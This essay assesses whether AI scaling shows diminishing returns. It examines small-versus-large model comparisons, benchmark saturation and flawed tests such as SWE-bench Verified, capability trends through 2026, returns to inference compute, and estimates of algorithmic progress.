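Later evidence about Orion points away from early saturation. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the model's technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws, but that OpenAI discontinued it anyway. According to the report, this is because scaling laws predict technical measures, which need not translate into economic value.

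The scaling laws have always predicted small gains from more computation. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, ten times the computation would lower the loss of a Chinchilla-sized model from 1.97 nats to about 1.92. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as one divided by the loss and calculates that it grows as the twentieth root of computation, so doubling accuracy takes about a million times as much computation. That figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from a fit without a loss floor. A company that expected another leap like the one to GPT-4 could be disappointed by a model that performed exactly as the laws predict.

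### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, formerly head of research at the AI company Cohere, bases her case on published models. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) asked whether bigger is always better. Her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the relationship between training computation and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Its examples include Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach) reports that Hooker finds the same trend across two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Hooker adds that scaling laws reliably predict only the pre-training loss, while results on practical tasks are "murky or inconsistent".

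Hooker has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, reports that her new company, Adaption Labs, is a bet on smaller models. The companies that defend scaling have an even larger financial interest in the opposite conclusion.

Part of the trend comes from a change in how developers use computation. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that if many people will use a model, it makes sense to train a smaller one on more text, because it is cheaper to run. Between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, for instance, training computation grew but the number of parameters did not. Developers also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so some small models perform well only because someone trained a large one first.

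More training text does not fully explain why Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, Hooker's main example. According to their developers, Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion. Falcon still used about five times as much computation, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Better text and better training methods must account for much of the difference. Hooker is therefore right that computation alone is a poor guide when comparing models from different developers and years. But a new model beating an old one is weak evidence about how the new model would have performed with more computation.

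Zhang and colleagues examined this question on the second version of the same leaderboard and added newer models that they tested themselves. They again estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, this time as a function of parameter count and release date. The table compares hard mathematics problems with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

| | Hard mathematics (MATH Level 5) | MMLU-Pro |
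|---|---|---|
| Top score with 13 billion parameters, earliest date | 3% | 15% |
| Top score with 13 billion parameters, latest date | 94% | 52% |
| Effect of size, early period | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Effect of size, late period | 0.76 | 0.47 |

Whether scale seems to have stopped helping depends on the test. In mathematics, the best small models score close to the maximum, so larger models have little room to do better. On MMLU-Pro, small models still score well below the maximum, and large models keep their advantage.

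The effect of model size grew on both tests. This effect is measured as the increase in the odds of a right answer with the logarithm of the number of parameters. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the parameters in the early period multiplied the odds by about 1.2 in mathematics and left them unchanged on MMLU-Pro. In the later period, it multiplied them by about 1.7 in mathematics and 1.4 on MMLU-Pro. Scaling does not seem to be losing its effect, though larger models may also have had better text or more careful later training.

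### Plateaus that come from the test

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, an essay from December 2025, Shukla plots MMLU-Pro scores against training computation and draws an S-shaped curve through the results. The curve reaches 90%, which Shukla treats as a rough stand-in for human-level general intelligence, at about 10^25 operations, then approaches a limit near 95%. He concludes that each further tenfold increase in computation adds only one or two points, and that scale alone will not produce general intelligence.

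Some flattening is unavoidable on a test scored out of 100. If each new model makes half as many mistakes as the last, scores might go from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5%. The gains shrink from 10 points to 5 to 2.5, although each model cuts errors by the same proportion.

The shape of Shukla's curve also comes from his choice of formula. He anchored the sigmoid to only two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and took its exponent from Hoffmann and colleagues. Two points cannot determine where a sigmoid levels off. Suppose one model scores 60% and another, with ten times the computation, scores 88%. Sigmoids with ceilings of 90%, 95% and 100% can all pass through both points. With another tenfold increase in computation, they predict scores of 89.9%, 94.0% and 97.3%. Shukla reports that other families of curves gave similar results, but the ones he names are also S-shaped, so they level off whatever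 the data.

The essay's figures are inconsistent about the ceiling. Shukla gives a gain of about 12 points per tenfold increase at 10^25 operations, and says that this rate falls by a factor of 3.6 with each further tenfold increase. Summed over all further increases, those gains total about 9.4 points. Starting from 90%, that gives a ceiling of about 99%, almost the maximum score on the test. One of the anchors is also doubtful, because Shukla puts Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 operations, but 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens imply about six times as many. Anthropic has not disclosed how much computation it used to train Claude.

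Faulty questions can make scores on a test level off well below 100%. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared mostly self-reported scores for 34 models. The five best at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, were within 1.3 points of each other, but their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, spanned 9.1 points. The coding scores alone could give the impression that the leading companies had all reached the same limit.

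Flawed tests may be a simpler explanation. In an audit of SWE-bench Verified published in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every flawed one would score about 84%, only slightly more than the 80.8% that Amin lists for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes scores below this limit hard to interpret.

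### The record since the warnings

Four series of measurements cover the period after the warnings. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on a scale without a fixed maximum. Epoch AI reports its values in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The research organisation METR estimates models' time horizons in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

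FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. Its first and latest top scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. Its scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

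| Measure | First value | Intermediate value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 142.3 (o1, December 2024) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| METR time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) | 214 minutes (GPT-5, August 2025) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | – | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
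| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The index is a fairly direct test of the warnings of late 2024. It rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months before December 2024 and by about 25 in the 21 months after. Its units are somewhat arbitrary, and equal gains may not be equally useful, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the claim that systems had stopped improving.

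Dubach also cites the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who considers the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 marginal compared with earlier ones. By METR's measure, GPT-5 could handle tasks about 60 times as long as GPT-4 could.

METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set of tasks, and a correction to its method in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%. The latest entry therefore supports continued growth up to the spring of 2026, but does not establish a precise rate. If later models are also recorded as "at least 16 hours", the chart will look flat even if the models are still improving, because METR has too few long tasks to measure them.

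The two FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the test. The first was on the original 50 problems, and the latest was on a corrected set of 43, after Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections alone are very unlikely to explain the rise from 5% to 97.6%. Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated, so future scores on it will level off near the maximum.

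Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and manages its memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing context. The first score is the one to compare with other models' scores. The 37-point difference is as large as many gains that people attribute to a new generation of models.

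Benchmarks can also overstate progress if their questions leak into the training data. Zhang and colleagues tested for this in the AIME 2025 mathematics competition by predicting each model's score from its result on an older test. Models released after the competition did slightly better than predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). With 90 models in the comparison, a modest effect could have gone undetected.

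Some evidence from outside the benchmarks is less encouraging. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on tasks from its own research as flat. In The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, Sutskever points out that models do well on difficult benchmarks yet fail at basic tasks, and he thinks that people learn far more efficiently. Test scores can rise even if both are right, because developers can train for the kinds of problem that tests contain. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark index as a measure of useful work.

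### Returns to longer reasoning

The companies that reported disappointing models in 2024 were already turning to inference computation, the computation a system uses while answering. Hu and Tong quote Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said that 20 seconds of thinking per hand improved a poker program as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Willison (2024) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who accepted that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had, but argued that scaling continues if one also counts the computation used after training.

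Inference computation may also have diminishing returns. Gundlach and colleagues point out that, under one popular model, doubling training computation and halving inference computation leaves performance unchanged. If the two can be traded in this way, exponential growth in inference computation would bring shrinking gains, as it does in training.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures where the gains from inference compute level off. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added earlier data from two cybersecurity tests. They let models use millions of tokens per attempt, replaced old parts of long conversations with summaries, and allowed up to 999 submissions. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, they told the model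 whether each submission was correct.

The table shows the average gain from raising the usual token budget to the largest one tested. Where the usual budget is a range, the table uses the upper end. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
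| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as having levelled off if, at the largest budget, it is rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in budget. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, where the gain was only 1.3 points but the budget grew by just 37%. All ten models tested on a set of cybersecurity challenges with budgets of 50 million tokens were also still improving. On HealthBench, all six models had levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens.

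Where a curve flattens also depends on the model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving with larger budgets. A plateau in one generation of models is therefore a poor predictor of the next generation's performance. However, the sample had only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

The method probably makes long runs look better than they are. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model did not know which one. This is close to the pass@k measure, which also rises with extra attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it was not. Someone who asks a question that nobody has answered usually cannot provide such feedback.

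### Separating the contributions

Continued progress doesn't rule out shrinking returns from pre-training on a fixed body of text, because other sources of improvement may be making up the difference. Suppose pre-training contributes 8, 4 and 2 points to three successive generations, while later training and longer reasoning contribute 2, 6 and 8. Each generation improves by 10 points, so the totals don't show that the contribution of pre-training is halving each time.

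Some comparisons hold the model fixed and change only how it is run, so pre-training cannot explain the differences in score. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from one model in two harnesses. Amin compares GPT-5.4 at two inference settings and finds that the higher setting raised its science score by 7.8 points relative to what its coding score would predict.

McFadyen and colleagues did the reverse, giving successive generations of models the same tools and token budgets. The newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, and solved them more consistently on five. Their improvement therefore cannot come only from using more computation per question. It could come from pre-training, reinforcement learning or both.

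Zhang and colleagues estimate top scores at a fixed number of parameters. For models with 13 billion parameters, the top score on hard mathematics rose from 3% to 94%, so most of that gain required no increase in size. The newer models could have had more text, better text, more reinforcement learning or training on the outputs of larger models, and the fit cannot separate the effects of these. The smaller rise on MMLU-Pro suggests that the same methods improve broad knowledge less, which may depend more on how much a model can store.

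*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates of how quickly developers learn to do more with the same computation. The estimates appear to agree that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, but the post argues that this is a coincidence. Two of them concern training, while the third concerns the cost of running a model and mostly reflects distillation. Adding them together, or using one to confirm another, would mix up different kinds of progress.

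The post's claims about training efficiency rely on a 2025 study that removed innovations from a model one at a time to measure each one's contribution. A critical reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that the study covered only six of the field's more than 40 innovations. It credits Muon, a newer method of adjusting a model's parameters, with roughly doubling efficiency by itself. It also describes a gain of more than tenfold on one benchmark without distillation or generated text. Neither side has shown how these gains combine in a leading commercial model, which may benefit less or more from an improvement than a small network does.

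A cleaner experiment would take several base models trained on the same text with different amounts of computation, give each the same later training and inference budget, and compare their final abilities. If those abilities converged, most of the recent progress would have come from something other than larger pre-training runs. If the gaps stayed the same or widened, pre-training would still be contributing, even where its effect on the loss looks small. Only a few companies could run this experiment at the scale of current systems, and they rarely publish even the losses of their base models.
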